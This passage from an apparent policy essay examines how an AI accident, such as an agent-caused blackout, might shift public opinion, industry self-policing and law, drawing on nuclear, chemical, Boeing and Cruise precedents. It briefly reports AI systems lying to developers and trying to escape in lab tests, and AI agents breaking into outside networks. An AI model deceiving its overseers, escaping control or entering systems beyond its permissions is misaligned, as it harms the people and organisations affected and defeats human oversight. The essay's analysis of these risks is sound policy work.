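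Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin then studied responses to hurricanes in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). People who read that a house had come through earlier storms unharmed were less willing to buy flood insurance or evacuate, even when the researchers told them how likely damage was. The participants seem to have assumed that the house was resilient when it had only been lucky.

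The effect reverses when people can see how close the disaster came. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes a disaster that did not happen from one that almost did. A house that survives a storm untouched is the first kind. If the storm also drops a tree on a neighbour's empty car, people can easily picture somebody sitting in it, and they become more willing to protect themselves. The same pattern appeared with Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

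Most of these participants were making hypothetical decisions, with no house of their own at stake, but airline records show a similar pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

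An AI company could describe the same break-in in two ways. It might report that an agent had entered an outside network and that engineers had stopped it within an hour, with no lasting damage. Or it might report that the agent had already found the password to a hospital's servers, and that an engineer noticed only because she happened to be working late. Both accounts could be true, but the first would tend to reassure people and the second to worry them. The company would usually write the first public account, so people would probably hear the reassuring version first.

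But better reporting might not lead people to agree. For *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991), Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of a technology the same accounts of breakdowns that had not become catastrophes. Supporters noticed that the safeguards had worked, while opponents noticed that something had gone wrong. Both groups became more convinced of their original views.

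### What a warning shot needs

In 2026, researchers worried about highly capable AI proposed eight conditions for a successful warning shot, meaning an event that leads to effective action against the larger danger. The event has to be likely enough to happen, and it has to come while there is still time to act. It has to be visceral, so that people feel its effects, and sudden, so that they notice a change. It also has to be unexpected, because an event people had predicted gives them no reason to revise their beliefs. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. It must cause a backlash against AI development, since frightened people could also demand more AI. Finally, somebody needs to have a workable response ready, which also matters for changes in the law.

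The conditions give very different results for the three imagined cases. The table leaves out likelihood because each case assumes the event happens.

| Condition | Grid failure | Epidemic | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time to act | Yes, if power returns within a week | Doubtful; the disease could occupy governments for years | Yes, but no date forces a decision |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes | Mostly for the victims |
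| Sudden | Yes | Fairly, over some weeks | No |
| Unexpected | Yes, since nobody told the agent to do it | The disease more than AI's part in it | Less each year |
| Attributed to AI | Probably, once investigators have the logs | Late or never | For some incidents |
| Backlash against AI development | Likely, along with calls for AI defences | Weak if AI also helps to find a treatment | Weak while AI defences seem to work |
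| Response available | Partly: shutdown plans, safety standards | Partly: stricter safeguards, screening of DNA orders | Partly: reporting rules |

People would be most likely to take the grid failure as a warning about AI. The epidemic would kill the most people, but it might be a poor warning because the public may never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Evidence of the AI system's role could also be missing if the company hadn't kept the group's conversations, or if the group had split its questions among several accounts and models.

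People may not take even a sudden accident as a warning about AI if its cause is identified late. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment causes deaths in several hospitals. One hospital might blame a power fault and another a bad software update, each in good faith. By the time somebody connected the deaths, many people would have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development conclude that the public needs to know beforehand what a dangerous event would look like, because few people will recognize one while it is happening.

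Nobody has tested the eight conditions against a full set of past accidents, and some may matter much more than others. Three Mile Island did almost no visible damage but still changed public opinion. The conditions are probably most useful as a list of ways a warning can fail.

### Opposite lessons from the same event

A backlash is only one possible reaction to the grid failure. Some people would conclude that companies should slow down until they can control their agents. Others would say that only better AI can detect and stop such an agent, so the country should build AI defences faster. A third group would point out that a hostile state could cause the same blackout on purpose, and would want their own country to get ahead of it.

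Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, has already drawn the second lesson from a real attack. In November 2025 it disclosed that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign automatically. It argued that such models were still worth developing because the same abilities made Claude crucial for cyber defence. That argument serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but defenders do need good tools.

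American leaders disagreed similarly in autumn 2026. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that leaders of companies developing the most capable models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. The public leaned toward the companies' view. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans considered competition with China more important than Democrats did.

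The facts of the accident ought to influence which lesson people draw. If the agent acted on its own and its developer can't say how to prevent a repeat, the case for slowing down is strong. If a defensive system already on the market would have blocked it, the case for more defences is stronger. If a foreign state directed it, concern about that state is reasonable, but could be a reason to seek an agreement with it instead of racing against it. These facts may take months to establish, and by then many people will have chosen a lesson that fits their earlier views, as Plous's participants did.

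The lessons are also partly compatible, since a government could restrict the riskiest agents and pay for better grid defences in the same year. The danger for people who want restrictions is that a government may pay only for defences, because they are easier to adopt and anger fewer companies.

### Getting used to cyberattacks

A mild form of the gradual-harm scenario was already under way in autumn 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI probably played a part in many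 of the new cases. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

These attacks score low on most of the conditions for a warning shot. They have no start date that everyone remembers, and security experts had predicted them for years. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. That assessment may well be right, and it places the attacks near the familiar end of Slovic's scale, with the rail crashes.

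The public has tended to remember cyberattacks that disrupted daily life. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, but only for a few hours, and the attack left little impression outside the security profession. The Colonial Pipeline attack damaged no equipment and never reached the pipeline's controls, but Americans noticed it because it led to petrol queues.

Research on the weather offers a clue about how quickly people might get used to AI-assisted attacks. In *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from across the United States. People commented on unusual temperatures at first, but less so after a few years of them. Their sense of normal seemed to depend on the weather of roughly the previous two to eight years. Yet the tone of their posts still worsened in extreme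 temperatures, so they had not become comfortable in them. Fraud victims and hospital staff might likewise hate each attack but no longer find it worth mentioning. Public discussion would then be a poor measure of the harm.

People don't always get used to steady harm. Traffic killed about 3,300 people in the Netherlands in 1971, more than 400 of them children. The deaths were spread over the year and across the country, much like gradual AI harms. After a journalist whose daughter had been killed wrote about the toll, parents and other campaigners organised under the name Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder") and pressed for safer streets. Their campaign made a scandal of deaths that many Dutch people had accepted. But the campaigners could point to a street and a car, whereas many victims of AI-assisted fraud wouldn't know that AI had been involved.

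It is too early to say whether people have got used to the 2026 attacks. Most of the major American polls on AI that autumn were taken in September and early October, before the attacks had drawn much attention. Asking the same questions again in 2027 would give better evidence.

### What Americans thought of AI in 2026

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited respondents, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey of 22–28 June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked a similar question in 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited respondents was only about two to one.

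By September several pollsters were asking about rogue AI directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. People who mainly fear human misuse may respond to an accident by demanding tougher policing of criminals.

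Half of the 1,502 registered voters in a September survey said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues voters cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*, Semafor). An organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the survey. It would presumably have preferred AI to rank higher, which makes the low ranking more believable.

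Several pollsters asked in 2026 about the speed of AI development. The Associated Press and NORC asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Earlier figures come from a Fox News poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from a May survey by YouGov (2026) for the *Economist*.

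| Poll | When in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Reported alarm was higher in September, after the break-ins, than in January, but lower than in May. These differences are not evidence of a trend, because the three organisations worded their questions differently and recruited people in different ways.

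Comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster is a better test. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. Quinnipiac called this "little changed". So answers to the clearest repeated question show no increase in concern after July. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become much more worried about runaway agents without expecting any harm from the AI in their phone.

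Answers to other questions may reflect a change in opinion, but they don't show when it happened. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov has no reading from just before July, so we can't tell how much of the rise came after the break-ins. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 18–21 September. By then prominent people in the industry had also issued warnings, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) noted about a similar poll. Any rise in September could have come from those warnings as easily as from the break-ins.

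The widening gap between how worried liberals and conservatives are about AI may matter more than the overall level of concern. In 2023 the two groups were about equally worried. If worry about AI becomes a mark of political identity, the two sides will have more reason to interpret an accident differently. But they still agreed on some AI issues in autumn 2026, when large majorities of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

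### Does concern need a disaster?

People who want stricter control of AI disagree about whether a disaster would help their cause. The pessimists expect the public to miss or misread the warning. *Will there be warning shots?* makes their case in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. It points out that in laboratory tests, AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape. People once expected such behavior to shock the world, it says, but the response was mostly indifference. Each new incident is only slightly worse than the last, so it seems like old news.

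The essay also argues that a disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI system, and so would teach them little about much stronger ones. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that the world needed them to build better defences quickly. The essay's main historical example is COVID-19. Experts had warned for years about leaks from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, and many scientists thought it at least possible that COVID-19 came from such a leak. Yet this kind of research continued largely unhindered around the world as of August 2025, although the United States was moving to stop funding it.

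The essay's other example could support a more hopeful view. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had not carried them out. Some officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an opening. A disaster caused by a weak AI system could likewise give politicians an opening to restrict much stronger ones, provided they already wanted to. But the opening could just as well go to anyone else with a plan ready, including people who want to speed up AI development.

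A more optimistic group thinks that concern can grow without a disaster. They argue that most people have not paid attention to AI, and that job losses, expert statements or harmless demonstrations could change that. They also think politicians will act sooner on AI than on most dangers once they see that it threatens their own lives. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one. The polls give this group some support. Although no AI disaster had happened, Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people more than doubled between 2021 and June 2026, and Gallup found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

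Critics of this view reply that people form many of their beliefs emotionally, and that living through an event usually persuades them more than an argument about a future danger. This is the main reason some people think a crisis is the most likely opportunity for large changes. During a crisis, politicians pay attention to proposals they had ignored, and everyone can see that others are worried too. Hardly any of the people who hold this view hope for a disaster, but they expect one to come anyway and want good proposals to be ready.

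The polling evidence suggests that each group is partly right. The optimists are right that opinion can move without a disaster, since most Americans already wanted slower development by September 2026. That leaves an accident less room to change minds about AI than Three Mile Island had with nuclear power, which most people still favoured in 1978. But the voters who ranked AI last of 13 issues were unlikely to punish a politician for neglecting it. A week-long blackout could move AI to the top of that list without changing many people's views of the technology. If people reacted as they did to distant nuclear accidents, much of that attention would fade within a year or so, though it would fade more slowly in the countries that had lost power.

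## What would AI companies do?

If an AI agent caused a blackout, its developer would probably say little until its lawyers understood what had happened. Rival developers would lose business even if they had been careful, because many customers and politicians would blame AI in general. In 2002, the business scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described this kind of shared reputation as a commons, because any one company can damage it for the rest, as one farmer's herd can ruin a shared pasture.

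Companies in this position gain from policing one another, but each would prefer the others to pay for it. Suppose six companies would each lose $2 billion if any of them caused a major accident, and that a joint inspection programme costing $300 million a year would lower the annual chance of one by five percentage points. The programme would save each company $100 million a year on average, or $600 million in total, so it is worth having if they share the cost, but no company would pay for it alone. If five of them did pay, the sixth, which might be the company that most needed inspecting, could stay out, save its $50 million share and still get most of the benefit.

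### How nuclear operators policed one another

American nuclear operators are the best example of an industry that overcame this problem. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told them to set and police their own standards, on top of the government's. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain how INPO changed the industry. Before the accident, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, executives realised that another accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others. They also hoped to avoid stricter government rules.

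The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry and described its inspections as of about 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people examined each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked at other companies' plants and came only for that inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two on the site. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plant operators to treat safety as ticking boxes.

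INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operating companies and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it then and there to people who knew the business as well as he did. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

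A bad grade also cost money. The operators insured their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which had access to INPO's grades and charged well-rated plants less. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer how it would get equally good oversight, and none ever tried. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, links the operators' finances even more directly by requiring the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more harm to the public than one plant's liability insurance covers.

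INPO also had a regulator behind it. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which did more inspections and sent sterner letters. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut. The owner then proposed a restart plan, but a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case convinced the industry that INPO had real power, but INPO's pressure had failed for more than two years before the government closed the plant.

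The industry's record did improve. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer over three decades, and the National Commission gives INPO part of the credit. INPO's share is hard to measure because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. Both INPO and the regulator also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick.

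INPO keeps its grades from the public so that plant staff will speak freely to inspectors. A review the industry commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the industry rejected the recommendation. People living near a plant therefore have to trust others to act on its grade.

### What Responsible Care achieved

The chemical industry responded to a far deadlier accident with a weaker programme. In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers launched Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours, but for years the programme did not require outside checks on whether they did. The American association could expel members, but executives mostly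 relied on pressuring one another at industry meetings.

King and Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic releases that American plants reported from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The programme may have attracted companies that wanted a better image without giving them much reason to pollute less.

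Responsible Care seems to have reassured investors anyway. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company pulled down the share prices of others in the industry, but less so after the programme began. Investors may have overestimated the programme. They may also have reasoned, sensibly, that it would help prevent new laws.

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents than on pollution. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that taking part reduced a plant's accidents by about two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms people living nearby. If AI companies behaved the same way, an industry body might do useful work on runaway agents but very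 little about gradual harms.

### Boeing and Cruise

A company can also withhold what it knows after an accident. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, the software that pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Federal prosecutors later said that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about how the software worked.

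After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty sensor readings and started rewriting the software. Its own safety review had found that MCAS was a safety problem. But in a public statement in November, Boeing drew attention to possible mistakes by Lion Air's pilots and mechanics, and called the MAX as safe as any airplane that had ever flown. In December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

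Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing had given prosecutors incriminating messages from one of its technical pilots in February 2019, but the FAA didn't receive them until October. The company dismissed its chief executive that December. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and in 2022 it paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors after the crashes.

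The self-driving car company Cruise had hours to decide what to say, while Boeing had weeks. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's staff planned to play a video of the accident at the meetings and rely on it to show what happened. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's statements to the press focused on the other driver.

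California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the country. The chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but didn't find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone. An AI developer could make the same mistake without planning a cover-up, by answering only what officials asked and waiting for them to find the rest.

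The accidents at Boeing and Cruise did little harm to their rivals. Airbus kept selling planes, and Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits and expanded. Passengers and officials could tell the companies apart, so the damage to one company's reputation didn't spread the way it had among nuclear operators. When the damage doesn't spread, rivals have less reason to police one another.

### How AI developers differ

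The companies that build the most capable AI models resemble nuclear operators in some respects and chemical makers in others.

| | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Chemical makers in the 1990s | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many companies? | Few (26 by 2010) | Many, most of them outside the programme | Few |
| Who can see a lapse? | Federal inspectors at the plant, INPO, insurers | Regulators, from reported releases | Mostly the developer |
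| Can customers leave? | Hardly; most had one local supplier | Usually | Fairly easily, unless they have built a lot around one model |
| Does insurance reward safety? | Yes, through INPO's grades | To some extent | Hardly yet |
| What do investors fear? | Another accident that halts the industry | Accidents at other companies, new laws | Lawsuits and new laws, but also falling behind |
| Are there foreign rivals? | Not for a local plant's customers | Yes | Yes, above all in China |

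The most hopeful similarity between the AI and nuclear industries is the small number of companies. The chief executives of six AI companies can meet in one room, and each would notice if another stayed away. But most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by lending inspectors to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineer examine an unreleased model. The National Commission saw a similar obstacle in oil drilling, where companies feared revealing their technology and breaking antitrust laws. An inspection body for AI would probably need more permanent inspectors and fewer on loan from rival companies.

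It would also have trouble finding out what to inspect. AI companies, unlike nuclear reactors, don't have federal inspectors on site. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent break-ins by AI agents only through outside research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but the EU's rules didn't require an independent investigation.

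Customers who can switch might leave the developer at fault for a rival. After the grid failure, though, a hospital or bank could not easily tell whether another company's agents were safer, and many would restrict all of them. The companies with the best safety records would then have a good reason to want public grades, which INPO's members never accepted, while companies with worse records would prefer a shared logo that did not rank them.

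Investors could push a company toward either candour or silence. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned share sale that its chatbots might lead to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A listed company that hides a serious fault can also be penalised for misleading investors, as Boeing was. But a company about to raise money has a strong incentive to delay bad news until after the sale.

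Foreign competition gives companies another reason to refuse strict standards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and that five more signed an updated version in July 2025. But an American industry body couldn't inspect these companies, so its members could always argue that a costly rule would only help their Chinese rivals. That argument is weaker if the rule also prevents accidents that would drive customers away.

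### Could insurers enforce good behaviour?

An insurer can refuse to cover a careless company without waiting for a new law. This is why the oil spill commission considered having a body like the nuclear industry's INPO share its evaluations with insurers as well as regulators (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). If customers or governments required AI developers to carry liability insurance, losing it could stop a developer from selling its most capable agents.

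Insurers are not ready for that role. They set prices from records of past losses, and few such records exist for AI. They also prefer losses that occur independently, as house fires in different cities usually do, but a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A serious accident would probably make more insurers withdraw at first.

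If insurers withdrew, developers would still face some pressure, because large customers dislike uninsured risks. Developers might then form a mutual insurer, as the nuclear operators did. Each member would be paying for the others' accidents, so it would want to know how they ran their tests. The insurer would need to see the test results and charge risky members more. Otherwise developers could become less careful, since the other members would pay most of the cost of any accident. No mutual could cover the whole cost of a week without electricity in several countries, so governments would have to decide who paid the rest.

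### What developers have promised to do together

Most of AI developers' promises concern prevention. Their safety policies typically set out tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards required at each level of ability, and who inside the company can stop a release. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies barely address how companies would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, executives from different companies might be discussing the most important questions with one another for the first time.

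Some clauses do take other companies into account, but they loosen the rules. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's approach lets it lower required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework has a similar provision. A company can reasonably say that its own restraint achieves little if a rival has already released something equally dangerous. But after an accident, each company could cite a rival's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own.

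The closest thing to a standing joint arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. In March 2025 the forum said that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information could help other developers check their agents for the same fault within days of the grid failure. The agreement does not commit members to halt those agents, lend engineers to the company in trouble or follow a common plan.

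The promises of autumn 2026 left this gap open. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment with the White House to strengthen their internal controls, accept outside assessments and have a committee of each company's board review progress. Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". In December, several developers also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible development, which LaCasse describes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Better controls could prevent some accidents, but a company that signed both documents could still respond to an accident entirely on its own.

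Laws require companies to tell governments about some accidents quickly. Under the EU's code of practice, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California gives them 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials would then have to decide whether to warn other developers.

Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies, grid operators and government agencies each file plans in advance. Each plan would state what event would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. In the grid failure, for example, it might find that the developer and the cloud companies each expected the other to cut off the runaway agent. Companies could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

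The paper supports this idea with experiments in which players had to pool money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much money would be enough, they stopped cooperating, although they all wanted to avoid the disaster. AI companies are in a similar position if they don't know what their rivals would do. Publishing plans would remove some of that uncertainty, but executives dislike limiting their future choices, and a plan written for one kind of accident may not suit another. A plan for a joint halt would also need legal approval beforehand, since competitors who agree to stop selling a product may be breaking competition law.

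### A working industry body or a public-relations one

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already preparing an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled for lack of support within the Trump administration. Hadas Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised the president against the idea. Meta may therefore not be a member when the body launches.

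The three companies took FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms, as their model. FINRA's power comes largely from the government. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA expels can't carry on that business. The AI body's founders have not said what powers it would have. Without a legal requirement to join or something equally strong, a developer that disliked a finding could leave.

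The histories of INPO and Responsible Care suggest that an effective industry safety body needs inspectors who can examine the systems themselves and are skilled enough to judge them. INPO matched the industry's salaries to get such inspectors. A regulator, insurer or other outsider also has to be able to penalize companies for bad findings, and members have to believe that another company's accident could ruin their own business. A public-relations body is more likely where companies report on themselves, face no penalty for breaking promises, and mainly want to delay legislation. The Center for Offshore Safety, which the oil industry created after the Deepwater Horizon spill, is such a body, or at least open to that suspicion. The National Commission wanted an independent safety institute, but the industry put the center inside its main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute.

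After the grid failure, rivals of the developer at fault would first try to show that their own agents were different. If governments and customers restricted everyone's agents anyway, the companies would have a much stronger reason to accept real inspections. They could announce a new body within weeks, but INPO's history suggests it would need years to gain real authority.

The epidemic would give companies less reason to police one another. Rivals would benefit from backing the developer's claim that the group could have succeeded without AI, because admitting that the group needed AI would cast suspicion on their own models. An industry body could test the claim if it had the group's conversations with the AI system. It would get those records only if the developer had agreed before the outbreak to share them, or if a court or regulator ordered the developer to hand them over.

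## When does an accident change a country's laws?

Some serious accidents lead to a new law within a year, while others lead only to years of hearings. The amount of harm explains little of the difference. A law is more likely to pass if somebody has already written a workable bill and has enough allies to get it past the people who would lose from it.

### Policy windows and focusing events

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate "streams", which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes. The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of possible solutions, which specialists may have worked on for years before anyone in power asked for them. The politics stream covers which party governs, what interest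 groups want, and what officials believe the public wants. Large changes become possible when advocates can bring the three together, usually during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster can open a window by drawing attention to a problem, but advocates still need a bill and enough votes to pass it.

Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, later defined the term narrowly enough for researchers to test the idea. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a definable place or group of people, or shows that such harm is possible. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to agree on a reassuring account first. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

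The grid failure fits this definition well. The epidemic fits it less well, judging by DeLeo and colleagues' conclusions about COVID-19. Experts had expected a pandemic, the disease took months to spread, and it wasn't confined to one place. COVID-19 still dominated the news and the US Congress's business, but by early 2021 the researchers saw little learning that would help with the next outbreak. Gradual harms fit the definition worst, because they have no sudden start.

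Birkland distinguishes attention, policy change and learning. Suppose a faulty signal causes a train crash. The headlines and hearings that follow are attention, and a new law is policy change. Learning requires officials to find out why the signal failed and choose a measure that makes another failure less likely. If the new law only gives more money to the railway police, policy has changed but nobody has learned much. School shootings in the United States, by contrast, get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, partly because each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation.

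In a 2005 lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland listed what makes some disasters attract more attention than others: media coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the effects spread, how many groups speak up, and how they talk about existing policy. He compared earthquakes with hurricanes to show why organised groups matter. California passed a law on safer school buildings a month after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, and more laws after later earthquakes. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy to a similar degree. In 1977 Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage, but it didn't create one for windstorms until 2004.

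Birkland attributes the difference between earthquakes and hurricanes to organisation. Seismologists and structural engineers had formed professional societies, kept working between earthquakes, and had influential allies such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. When no particular earthquake was under discussion, witnesses before Congress talked mainly about the national earthquake programme, while witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief, whether or not a storm had just struck. But the earthquake specialists also had an easier case to make. Earthquakes come without warning, which makes people more willing to prepare, and stronger buildings are more popular than restrictions on where people may build. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from organisation.

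### Five American accidents

The five accidents below had very different legal results.

| Accident | Direct harm | What stood ready | Main legal result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | A drug bill that had been in Congress for about five years | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Under nine months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No immediate deaths; one reactor ruined | A regulator with broad powers | New safety rules, mostly from the regulator | Weeks for the first orders, 17 months for the main emergency-planning rule |
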